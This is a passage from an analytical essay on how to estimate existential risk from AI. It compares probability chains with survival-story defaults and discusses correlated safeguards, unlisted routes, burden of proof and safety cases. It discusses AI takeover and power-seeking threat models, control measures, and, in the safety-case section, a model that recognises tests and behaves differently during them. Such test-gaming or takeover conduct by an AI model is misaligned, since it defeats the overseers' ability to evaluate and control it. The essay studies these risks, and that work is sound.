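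Carlsmith's positive version tests for the first of these problems but not for a deeper one. It changes the wording but keeps the structure, in which catastrophe still requires every protection to fail. A harder test would be to ask the same person for a list like Soares's, in which survival requires every condition to be met. Suppose a cautious forecaster gives every item on both lists a 50% chance. With six steps to catastrophe, she puts the risk at 1.6%. With six conditions for survival, she puts survival at 1.6%, and so the risk at 98.4%. She can't believe both, so she would learn that at least some of her 50% estimates meant only that she didn't know.

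Soares and Carlsmith seem to have opposite instincts about which of these lists to write. Soares sees survival as the narrow target, while Carlsmith admits that his picture of catastrophe feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of that type are generally wrong. Both futures look narrow when described in enough detail. Carlsmith suggests that it might be valuable to expand his argument into many more premises, to bring out requirements that six premises could hide. A fair comparison would expand the requirements for survival as well.

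### Safeguards that fail together

If extra safeguards can always shrink a default, anyone defending the default needs a reason why those safeguards wouldn't help. The best reason would be evidence that the safeguards tend to fail together.

The moderate optimist's numbers show how much difference this makes. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be forgiving or harsh. In a forgiving world each of the four safeguards has a 90% chance of working, and in a harsh one each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every safeguard still has a 50% chance, but the probability that all four fail is now:

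0.5 × 0.1^4 + 0.5 × 0.9^4 = 0.328

The risk is about 33%, five times the 6.25% in the table. Each entry in the table should be the probability that a safeguard works *if the earlier ones have failed*, which here is 50%, 18%, 11% and 10%. Using 50% for all four assumes that the failure of one safeguard is no evidence about whether the others will work.

Adding more safeguards also helps much less in this example. Ten of them leave a 17% risk, whereas ten independent ones would leave a 0.1% risk. If no safeguard could work in a harsh world, the risk would stay at 50% or more no matter how many safeguards people thought of.

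Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to the four stories are "structurally independent", meaning that optimists must answer them one at a time. But if the safeguards themselves were independent, that would help optimists, because the failure of one would be no reason to expect the others to fail. The case for a high estimate is stronger where the challenges overlap, and the philosophers grant that those to alignment and oversight partly overlap. An AI in strategic conflict with people is hard both to align and to control.

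Cappelen and colleagues' own arguments suggest that competition is a wider common cause. Companies and countries racing each other find it hard to agree on a ban, and they are tempted to give up a little control over their systems in exchange for a lot more power. If an AI were harmlessly indifferent to people and left the Earth, developers would go back to work on one they could exploit. So the race could weaken the cultural plateau, oversight and alignment at the same time. In their later replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues again say that one challenge to alignment is that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. In the original paper, they explain this partly by competition too, since companies will want AI workers that help them beat other companies. That argument is weaker, because human employees also help their firms compete, and this rarely makes them want to destroy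 anyone.

The failure of one safeguard may also make another more likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, nobody is alarmed, and development continues until a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. If the safety technology had failed, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. They infer that people who hope for a ban should prepare to make use of accidents as well as try to prevent them. Whether or not that advice is right, if a failure of oversight makes a ban more likely, the chance that both safeguards fail is lower than the product of their separate failure rates.

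A common cause also can't raise the risk above the chance that the best safeguard fails, because humanity survives if any safeguard works. Even if the moderate optimist's four safeguards always failed together, her estimate would be 50%. To defend a figure like Soares's, one would have to show that every safeguard is weak on its own, including those that don't depend on human competence. Someone who gives a technical plateau a 20% chance can't put destruction above 80%, however badly people handle everything else.

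## How does each form deal with possibilities nobody has listed?

Unlisted possibilities bias the two kinds of estimate in opposite directions. A probability chain leaves out routes to catastrophe that skip one of its steps, so even if every number in it is right, its product is only a lower bound on the total risk. An estimate that presumes catastrophe and then allows for each known safeguard may be too high, because something the forecaster never thought of might save humanity after those safeguards have failed.

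Unlisted possibilities have included both dangers and safeguards. Nobody had listed the ozone hole over Antarctica as a danger, and laboratory bacteria turned out to be weak outside the laboratory, a safeguard that the biologists at Asilomar hadn't planned.

A catch-all residual is the probability a forecaster sets aside for routes to an outcome that she hasn't listed. If she uses a chain, she adds a residual for catastrophe to the product. If she starts from a default of catastrophe, she needs a residual for survival. The pessimist who gave each of the four survival stories a 10% chance put destruction at 65.6%. If she also gives a 20% chance that something else saves humanity if those four fail, her estimate falls to 52.5%.

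A well-made chain already allows for unlisted safeguards, so the two forms aren't exact mirror images. Carlsmith's 40% for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment should allow for anything that might stop AI at that point, including things he couldn't name. But his steps don't allow for other routes to disaster.

### Outside the six premises

After multiplying his premises to get about 5%, Carlsmith adds "maybe a percentage point or two" for catastrophes that don't fit them, and calls this adjustment especially unprincipled. His examples are close to the cases in his chain. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A company might release one by accident, or a system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. If the allowance is two points, more than a quarter of the total risk comes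 from outside the chain. But he also says he would feel a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. He evidently thinks the chain covers most of the danger from power-seeking AI.

Even with the extra points, his estimate covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power against people's wishes. It leaves out cases where AI empowers the wrong people and cases where AI systems with bad goals cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power.

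Misuse is probably the best-known route of this kind. In *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet. If one exists, a superintelligent system might find it in a few years, whereas human scientists would have taken centuries or never found it. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking such a system for an extremely contagious and deadly virus. He points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. According to a historian he cites, police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. The cult didn't have enough skill to carry out its plan, and Nielsen worries that AI would supply it.

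Developers can train their systems to refuse such requests, but he doubts this would protect people for long, because others could remove the training or build systems without it. He thinks the underlying danger is the power AI confers, whether people or machines use it.

If Nielsen is right, someone who is certain that alignment is easy should give Carlsmith's third premise a probability of zero, which makes the product zero, but should still worry about the cultist. Nielsen thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether once they have decided that AI won't go rogue. He also argues that alignment research makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up its development. In that case, work that lowers the probability of a listed step could raise the residual, and a forecaster who changed one would have to change the other.

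The computer scientist Boaz Barak describes several more routes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). One is a takeover by a few people. Human officials sometimes leak documents, resign or refuse when a government tells them to persecute its opponents, and AI systems that replaced them might do none of these. If the result were a permanent dictatorship, nearly everyone would have lost any say over the future, even though every AI system had done what its owners wanted. (Whether this counts as an AI catastrophe depends on whether "humanity" can lose its power while a handful of humans keep theirs.)

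Barak also has a category he calls "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single one is the cause. He compares it to the First World War, which no country involved had intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to national security and research inside AI companies. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and strikes first.

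Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be in a way that falls under the catch-all, so the catch-all is the largest item on his list. That doesn't justify doubling Carlsmith's 5%, because the outcomes Barak worries about include some that humanity could recover from, such as the end of democracy in the United States, and because he thinks things are more likely than not to go well.

Carlsmith's chain also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any AI seeking power or doing a trillion dollars of damage. In that case, his fourth premise would be false.

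These routes also limit the use of a default estimate as an upper bound. In the four survival stories, alignment saves humanity from destruction by AI with bad goals, but it doesn't protect against an obedient AI that follows the cultist's orders. An estimate based on safeguards against takeover can therefore overstate the risk of takeover, because it omits some safeguards, and understate the risk of AI catastrophe as a whole, because it omits misuse.

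Each extra route still needs its own argument, or the list becomes a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it makes finding and fixing faults much cheaper. He is less sure about biological weapons, though an attacker would also need materials and equipment. Nielsen takes seriously the reply that institutions would respond to early problems as they have in the past, for example by controlling the machines that make DNA. He expects this to work in the short term but doubts it will keep working as AI improves.

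### Do people notice what is missing?

An experiment about cars suggests that residuals of this kind tend to be too small. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a type of diagram that engineers draw to sort all the ways a system could fail into branches. The diagram covered the reasons a car might not start, and its full version had seven branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems".

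Students who saw the full tree estimated how many failures in a hundred belonged to each branch, and on average they put about 8 under "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system or vandalism. Those three branches had 39 failures in the full tree, so the students with the shorter tree should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put 14. Only 6 of the 39 failures moved there, and the rest went to the branches that were still visible. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 to 43. Experienced mechanics made a smaller version of the same mistake, raising their figure for "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have.

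Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. All three could affect someone who reads a list of premises about AI. She may not think of a permanent dictatorship, be unsure whether it belongs under "disempowerment", or assume that a long report would have included it.

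This is a reason to be suspicious of a residual of one or two percentage points, but it doesn't show that the right figure is much higher. Fischhoff and his colleagues deliberately removed large branches, whereas Carlsmith tried to include what mattered most. Their experiment shows that people are bad at judging how complete a list is. The same weakness would affect a pessimist who looks at four survival stories and can't think of a fifth.

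The obvious remedy is to name more of the possibilities, but this has a side effect, which Tversky and Koehler explain in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people judge probabilities by comparing how much support they can find for a hypothesis with how much they can find for its alternative:

judged probability = support for the hypothesis / (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

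The support depends on the description, because a list of specific cases brings more reasons to mind than a general label does. This explains the unpacking effect in the students' estimates of natural deaths. It also means that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the hypothesis.

Suppose a reader finds 1 unit of support for "AI catastrophe" and 4 for "no catastrophe", so she puts the risk at 20%. If someone describes the catastrophe as a takeover, an engineered plague or a permanent dictatorship, her support for it might rise to 2, and her estimate to 33%. If someone instead describes four ways of surviving, her support for "no catastrophe" might rise to 9, and her estimate would fall to 10%. She has learned no new facts in either case. If someone describes both outcomes in detail, her estimate would be 18%, close to where it started.

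So a forecaster who unpacks her residual should unpack the hopeful side with equal care. It may also help to ask how many futures out of a hundred would end in catastrophe, since Tversky and Koehler found that this kind of error is smaller when people judge frequencies. But the error doesn't disappear, since people in the car experiment made it even while estimating failures per hundred.

### How does evidence bear on "something else"?

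A residual is also hard to revise. To update on new evidence, a forecaster has to say how probable that evidence would be under each hypothesis. She can't do this for "something nobody has thought of" because it makes no predictions.

Philosophers of science call this the problem of the catch-all hypothesis. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He and others could work out how an undiscovered planet near the Sun, or a belt of small bodies, would affect the orbit. But they could not work out how probable the shift was if the explanation was something nobody had thought of. The explanation turned out to be general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that estimating such a probability would require predicting the future of science.

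Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to catastrophe by a route on her list, 10% to catastrophe by some unlisted route, and 80% to a safe outcome. She then sees a test result that is half as likely if the listed route is real as it is if the outcome will be safe. A safe outcome goes from eight times as probable as the listed route to sixteen times as probable. The probability of catastrophe by an unlisted route now depends on how likely the result would be on such a route, which she has no good way to estimate. If the result is just as likely there as on a safe outcome, that probability rises slightly, to 10.5%. If it is a tenth as likely, the probability falls to about 1%.

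Salmon proposed that scientists compare only the theories they have and leave out the catch-all, which covers every possibility nobody has listed. This is enough for choosing between two theories of Mercury's orbit, but not for estimating total risk, which includes the risk from unlisted possibilities. It also doesn't help a pessimist work out whether a test result makes an unlisted safeguard more likely.

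She can still learn from how often surprises have happened before. If forecasters had listed the true cause of nine in ten past disasters, she would have a reason to keep the residual small. She can also move possibilities out of the residual by describing them in enough detail to test. For instance, once someone describes gradual disempowerment, researchers can look for signs that people are losing the ability to overrule automated decisions.

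### What if the whole argument is wrong?

A residual covers routes that are missing from a list, but the reasoning behind the list may also be faulty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to allow for this. They point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability *if the expert's argument is sound*. Where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

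P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the possibility that the report is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues had in mind reports on whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the world.

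The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. "Probing the Improbable" cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. It divides the possible flaws into three kinds: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may be a poor application of it, or the calculation may contain a mistake. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

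In a chain about AI, the theory might be that capable agents tend to seek power, and the model is the list of steps. If someone gives the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, gives the steps an 88% chance of representing it well if it is, and trusts the multiplication, she should trust the whole argument about 70% (0.8 × 0.88). Suppose that the chain gives 5%, and that she would put the risk at 30% if the argument turned out to be unsound. Her overall estimate is:

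0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.125

The 5% has become 12.5%. Someone who begins with an argument for 90%, trusts it equally and has the same 30% to fall back on gets:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

Doubt about the argument has raised one estimate and lowered the other. In both cases it moves the estimate towards the risk if the argument is unsound, so the result depends heavily on that fallback figure. The counts of past cases give two candidates for it, 4.5% from failed warnings about technology and 86% from past domination.

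| Risk if the argument is unsound | Argument for 5%, trusted 70% | Argument for 90%, trusted 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (failed warnings) | 4.9% | 64% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 72% |
| 86% (past domination) | 29% | 89% |

Two people who accept the same chain, and trust it to the same degree, can therefore reach estimates of 5% and 29%. They differ in their default presumptions, which are what they would expect if they learned nothing from the chain. Making the chain longer or more careful doesn't remove the need to choose a default presumption, unless the added care raises their trust in the chain to nearly 100%.

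The formula matters most for people with extreme estimates. Thorstad's six probabilities multiply to one in five million. If he gave even a 1% chance that his reasoning was badly wrong, and a 5% risk in that case, his estimate would rise to about one in two thousand, or 2,500 times as high. He might answer that his probabilities already allow for his mistakes, but it is hard to believe that six separate judgments about the coming decades could be so reliable. Ord and colleagues note that doubt will likewise lower extremely high estimates.

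An estimate that already includes some doubt needs a smaller correction. Carlsmith writes that most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI, and that he chose to work on the subject because he worries about it too. He tried to allow for this "hazily" in his probabilities, along with his suspicion that very specific visions of the future are usually wrong. Applying the formula to his 5% may therefore count some of that doubt twice.

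Further arguments can also reduce the doubt if they are independent. If two such arguments each have a 30% chance of being unsound, there is only a 9% chance that both are. But the second-species argument and Carlsmith's chain share the assumption that capable agents will tend to seek power. If that assumption is false, both probably fail, so the chain supports the presumption much less than independent evidence would.

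### Does uncertainty favour either side?

People often say that it is overconfident to expect a catastrophe from advanced AI, since nobody can predict what it will do. In 2023 Scott Alexander called one version of this argument the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. In Alexander's caricature, we have no idea what will happen, and therefore everything will be fine. He objected that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Anyone who gives AI catastrophe much less than that must have some other reason, and should say what it is.

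Some defenders of high estimates distinguish projects that usually succeed from projects that usually fail unless people know exactly what they are doing. Engineers have built so many bridges that a stranger who knows nothing about the next one can expect it to stand. But first launches of new rockets often fail, and skilled attackers often get into computer systems whose owners thought them secure. In these cases, learning how little the builders understand should make an observer more worried. If AI is like a new rocket, and also like a system with a skilled attacker inside it, then uncertainty about the future gives no reason to expect survival, and an optimist would have to offer a specific reason for hope.

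This is right about rockets, but as Englander told Yudkowsky, the two sides disagree about whether AI resembles one. In the formula, the rocket argument gives a high fallback figure and the bridge argument a low one. Uncertainty about AI is not a reason to use one rather than the other.

Ignorance isn't evidence for catastrophe either. Alexander's 50% comes from dividing the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" and giving each an equal share. Someone could just as well divide it into extinction, survival without power, and survival with power. If the first two count as catastrophe, equal shares put its probability at 67%. A different three categories (nobody builds very advanced AI, somebody builds it safely, or somebody builds it and causes a catastrophe) give 33%. Psychologists have found that people, even experts in decision analysis, lean towards equal shares for whatever categories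 an experimenter gives them. The 50% works as a challenge to somebody who claims to know nothing and still feels safe, but as a forecast it is no better supported than the 33%.

Cowen could also reply that he does know something, since people have often been unable to foresee the effects of a new technology and have so far come through. That is a real argument, and it no longer relies on uncertainty alone, but it is the argument from failed warnings and has all the weaknesses of that record.

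Uncertainty does rule out an extreme overall estimate for someone who only moderately trusts her own argument, unless her fallback estimate, for the case where the argument is unsound, is also extreme. Suppose she trusts the argument 70%. If it implies a 99% risk of catastrophe, she can keep her overall estimate above 95% only if her fallback estimate is 86% or more. If it implies that catastrophe is impossible, she can stay below 1% only if her fallback estimate is about 3% or less. Either fallback may be defensible, but she would need evidence from outside her original argument to defend it.

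## Who has to prove what?

Optimists and pessimists about AI often say that the other side bears the burden of proof. They may mean an epistemic burden, which requires someone to give reasons before a belief is warranted, or a practical burden, which requires someone to show that something is safe before going ahead with it.

These burdens can fall on different people. Suppose a forager brings home a mushroom that nobody can identify. A guest who says it is poisonous owes the others a reason, and without one they shouldn't believe her. But they shouldn't eat it either, and the forager has to show it is safe before he serves it.

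### The burden of giving reasons

Someone who uses a probability chain to warn about AI bears most of the burden of proof. Carlsmith has to support all six of his premises, whereas a critic can cut his final probability to a tenth by giving a good reason to cut the probability of one premise to a tenth. If the argument instead presumes catastrophe by default, the sceptic bears most of the burden. She has to name a safeguard and show that it will work, while the pessimist only has to find a serious fault in each one she names.

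*Why They Disagree* offers a little evidence about which side gives more reasons in ordinary debate. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Guests gave an average of 5.85 premises for a pessimistic conclusion about AI and 5.47 for an optimistic one. The researchers suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length, though any extra burden was small.

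Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticising arguments for danger. They write that their focus on survival stories "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". Listeners tend to dismiss stories about how AI might destroy humanity as speculative, but a sceptic who expects people to stay in control is also relying on a story about the future, perhaps one she has never examined. Vredenburgh welcomes this shift in the burden of proof because it makes confident people spell out what they assume about human institutions as well as about AI.

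This demand is fair to someone who is sure that humanity will survive. It is less fair to someone who simply finds the case for danger unconvincing, since she can point out a gap in an argument without having her own forecast. Cappelen and colleagues also have to defend their claim that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity if nothing stops it. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that this claim requires a destructive conflict between AI and people, which they haven't substantiated.

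In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they never meant to prove that alignment will fail, only to give reasons for thinking success less likely. That is sensible, but it greatly weakens the burden-shifting claim, because anyone who thinks a probability should be higher or lower has to give reasons.

Andreessen puts the burden of proof on people who worry about AI catastrophe, with his rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He asks what testable hypothesis they have, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complains that the only answer he usually gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is right that this is no reason to believe it will. But he also writes that AI has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. If he means that to cover every future system, he needs to support it too.

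Likelihood ratios show how much proof his rule requires for an extraordinary claim, meaning one that starts with a very low probability. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a thousand. Raising her estimate to 50% would take evidence about a thousand times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising it to 1% would take a ratio of only about ten. So it would take extraordinary proof to convince her that a catastrophe is coming, but much weaker evidence could persuade her that the risk deserves attention.

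Her starting figure also needs a defence. Andreessen finds it extraordinary that software might turn on its owners. Someone impressed by the comparison with gorillas may find it just as extraordinary that people would keep power forever over machines far more capable than themselves.

### Choosing the baseline

One objection to both demands is that whoever picks the baseline settles the dispute in advance. If neither side in a debate has any evidence, the audience learns nothing about AI, and its verdict depends entirely on who carries the burden of proof. It should expect destruction if sceptics carry the burden, since they can't name a working safeguard, and safety if pessimists carry it, since they can't show any danger.

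The objection is weaker once both sides give reasons and turn them into probabilities, because a consistent estimate doesn't depend on which side had the burden of proof. This suggests testing any such argument by moving the burden to the other side. If the conclusion no longer follows, it depended on the default presumption, not just on the reasons given.

Dung thinks that neither side may presume its view is true until someone disproves it. He proposes using both methods, with a chain giving a lower bound on the risk and survival stories giving an upper bound. Someone who gets 5% from the chain and 22% from the survival stories can place the risk between them. If she gets 30% from the chain instead, at least one of her estimates is wrong. But the bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them, and both must be about the same outcome.

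Dung describes a neglected survival story in which many superhuman AI systems don't share human goals, but humanity survives because any system that tried to take control would meet resistance from the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story. They also accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has allowed for illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons for staying away. However, hosts know those reasons from many earlier parties, and nobody has yet observed how a civilisation fares when superintelligence arrives.

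### Big bang, low bar

People often have to act before anyone has met the epistemic burden. Price (2023) offers a slogan for this situation in the title of his paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The worse a possible disaster would be (the bang), the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it (the bar). Price, a philosopher, developed the slogan from an earlier paper with Matthew Connolly. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

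His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. On the day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

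Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally the people who wanted to launch had to prove that it was safe. NASA's management claimed to aim for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated the risk at about one in 100.

Price compares this with how hospitals treat chest pain. An emergency room accepts many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse than keeping a healthy patient for a few hours. By the same reasoning, a scientist who wants everyone to set aside the risk of extinction needs to be far surer of her view than a colleague who only wants people to look into it. Price says he is assigning only the practical burden of proof, not taking a position on how likely the danger is.

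Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The comparison is loose because airlines reached that rate after decades of learning from crashes, and it is an average over tens of millions of flights a year. No AI developer could measure the chance of a catastrophe by averaging over so many trials.

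### Working out a threshold

The bar also depends on what a precaution costs and how well it works. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a loss of 1,000 units. If the risk is *p*, the precaution saves an average of 0.5 × *p* × 1,000 units, so it is worth taking when:

500 × *p* > 1, which means *p* > 0.2%

More generally, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the product of the size of the loss and the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

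At the superforecasters' 1%, this precaution saves 5 units for every 1 it loses, and at Carlsmith's original 5% it saves 25. Both should therefore accept the precaution, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of five. Thorstad should reject it, because he puts the risk at one in five million. If the precaution lost 50 units instead, perhaps by delaying useful medicines, the threshold would rise to 10%. Carlsmith's original estimate would then be too low to justify the precaution, but Kokotajlo's 65% would still be well above the threshold. A supposed precaution that makes the risk worse isn't justified at any probability of catastrophe.

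A larger loss lowers the threshold, and if the loss were ten million units, even Thorstad's estimate would just reach it. Counting every life that might exist in the future can make the loss so large that practically any chance of preventing it outweighs every ordinary concern. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. However much the victim doubts him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for the doubt.

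Price imagines the NASA official making a similar complaint, that the engineers would never let him launch if tiny probabilities mattered. Price calls this a reasonable point, and thinks any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. Boisjoly had helped to design the boosters, whereas a mugger has no such expertise. Price adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities experts have given are very far from tiny. This answers the objection only if those probabilities deserve some trust.

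Price's slogan also doesn't settle which decisions to assess together. Vredenburgh raises this difficulty for the precautionary principle, the rule that a decision-maker shouldn't choose a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm. One more AI system may add so little risk that the principle allows it. The same could be true of each of the next hundred systems, even if together they add a risk that the principle forbids.

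The threshold calculation partly avoids this problem. Suppose that each of a hundred systems adds a risk of 0.01%. A precaution that costs 1 unit for every system isn't worth taking, whether a government considers the systems separately or together. But a single law that costs 1 unit and halves the risk from all of them saves about 5 units, which the government would only find out by considering the systems together. Cappelen and colleagues reply to Vredenburgh that each year of development also makes AI harder to remove from society, and that a government should count this effect too. They think an ideal use of the principle would at some point require a ban, though in practice it might be hard to tell when.

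### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of existential risk from AI in a calculation like this. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic.

A forecaster estimating the probability of extinction by AI has to rely on her own judgment. Insurers can use past car accidents to estimate the risk of future ones, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small ones to large ones. Nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates based on such judgment "feelings dressed up as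 numbers".

People's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

We also can't tell whom to believe from forecasters' records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who give the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%, even for events with a one in a million chance. With a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence which forecaster was better. Someone who greatly exaggerates the chance of rare disasters could therefore have an excellent record.

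They also have a political argument. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify this with more than a guess to those who lose out, such as companies that want to release their models openly. They conclude that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric" and falls on people who call for restrictions. Price also thinks the burden is asymmetric, but he puts it on the other side, because he is worried about ignoring a real danger and they are worried about acting on an imaginary one.

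The usual reply is that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked whether good policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

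Price wrote before their essay, but he also has an answer to it. Risk managers often have to work with rough and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment. They can't avoid this by waiting, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that rejects a cheap and effective precaution is acting as if the risk were below the threshold, whether or not it states a probability.

Checking whether a risk exceeds a threshold also requires much less accuracy than forecasting it. The tournament's two medians differ by a factor of eight, but both are above 0.2%, so either would justify the 1-unit precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even the lower median, 0.38%, may be a vast overestimate, and nobody can rule that out. Their argument is strongest against burdensome measures, such as halting AI development, where the decision depends on whether the risk is 1% or 20%. It is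 weaker against less burdensome measures, some of which they support anyway. Their point about justification also applies to companies, since people who never agreed to let companies risk their lives can ask those companies to justify doing so.

Another reader raised a difficulty that better forecasting wouldn't remove. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. With asteroids, it can compare the risk if nobody acts with the risk if somebody builds a deflection system. AI has no such natural baseline, because people create the danger and companies already make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. Without a baseline, the threshold calculation's assumption that the precaution halves the risk may be as hard to defend as any estimate of the risk itself.

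### Safety cases

Some industries put the practical burden of proof on the company that creates the danger. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain required the operator of every offshore platform to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is acceptably safe. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case, so inspectors don't have to prove that the platform is dangerous to keep it from operating.

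An AI developer could do the same before deploying a powerful model. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe several arguments the developer might make, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it if it tried, and that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The last two closely resemble the oversight and alignment survival stories, but here the developer has to defend them for one particular model, which it can test.

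Testing alone can't establish a very low risk. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, and the tests resemble real use, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a thousand tests, that limit is 0.3% per use. To reach Price's one in ten million, the developer would need about thirty million tests. Even then, the results would prove little about a model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. A safety case therefore also needs some understanding of why the model behaves well.

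A company can also write a safety case without really asking whether its product is safe. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that many of the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They had formally accepted the practical burden of showing that the aircraft was safe, but still treated safety as the default.

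The European Union and California both have binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but neither goes as far as Britain does with oil platforms. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to give regulators a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case. But signing is voluntary, and companies that do sign can release a model without waiting for regulators to approve the report.

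## How should evidence from language models change each kind of estimate?

Carlsmith published his report in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Since then, language models have gone from answering questions to working on a task for days without help. People who started from his chain of probabilities and people who started from a presumption that AI would dominate both have to take this into account, but they do it in different ways.

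### Changing the steps of a chain

In a chain, evidence bears on particular steps. A reader who thinks language models have settled Carlsmith's first two premises, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and that there will be strong incentives to build them, can set both to 100%. If she leaves his other four numbers alone, the risk rises from about 5% to about 10%:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.099

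Some people will still dispute whether any current system has all three APS properties, but the other four numbers are a bigger problem. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty covered APS systems built by any method. We now know that they are being developed from language models, which learn from human writing before developers train them further.

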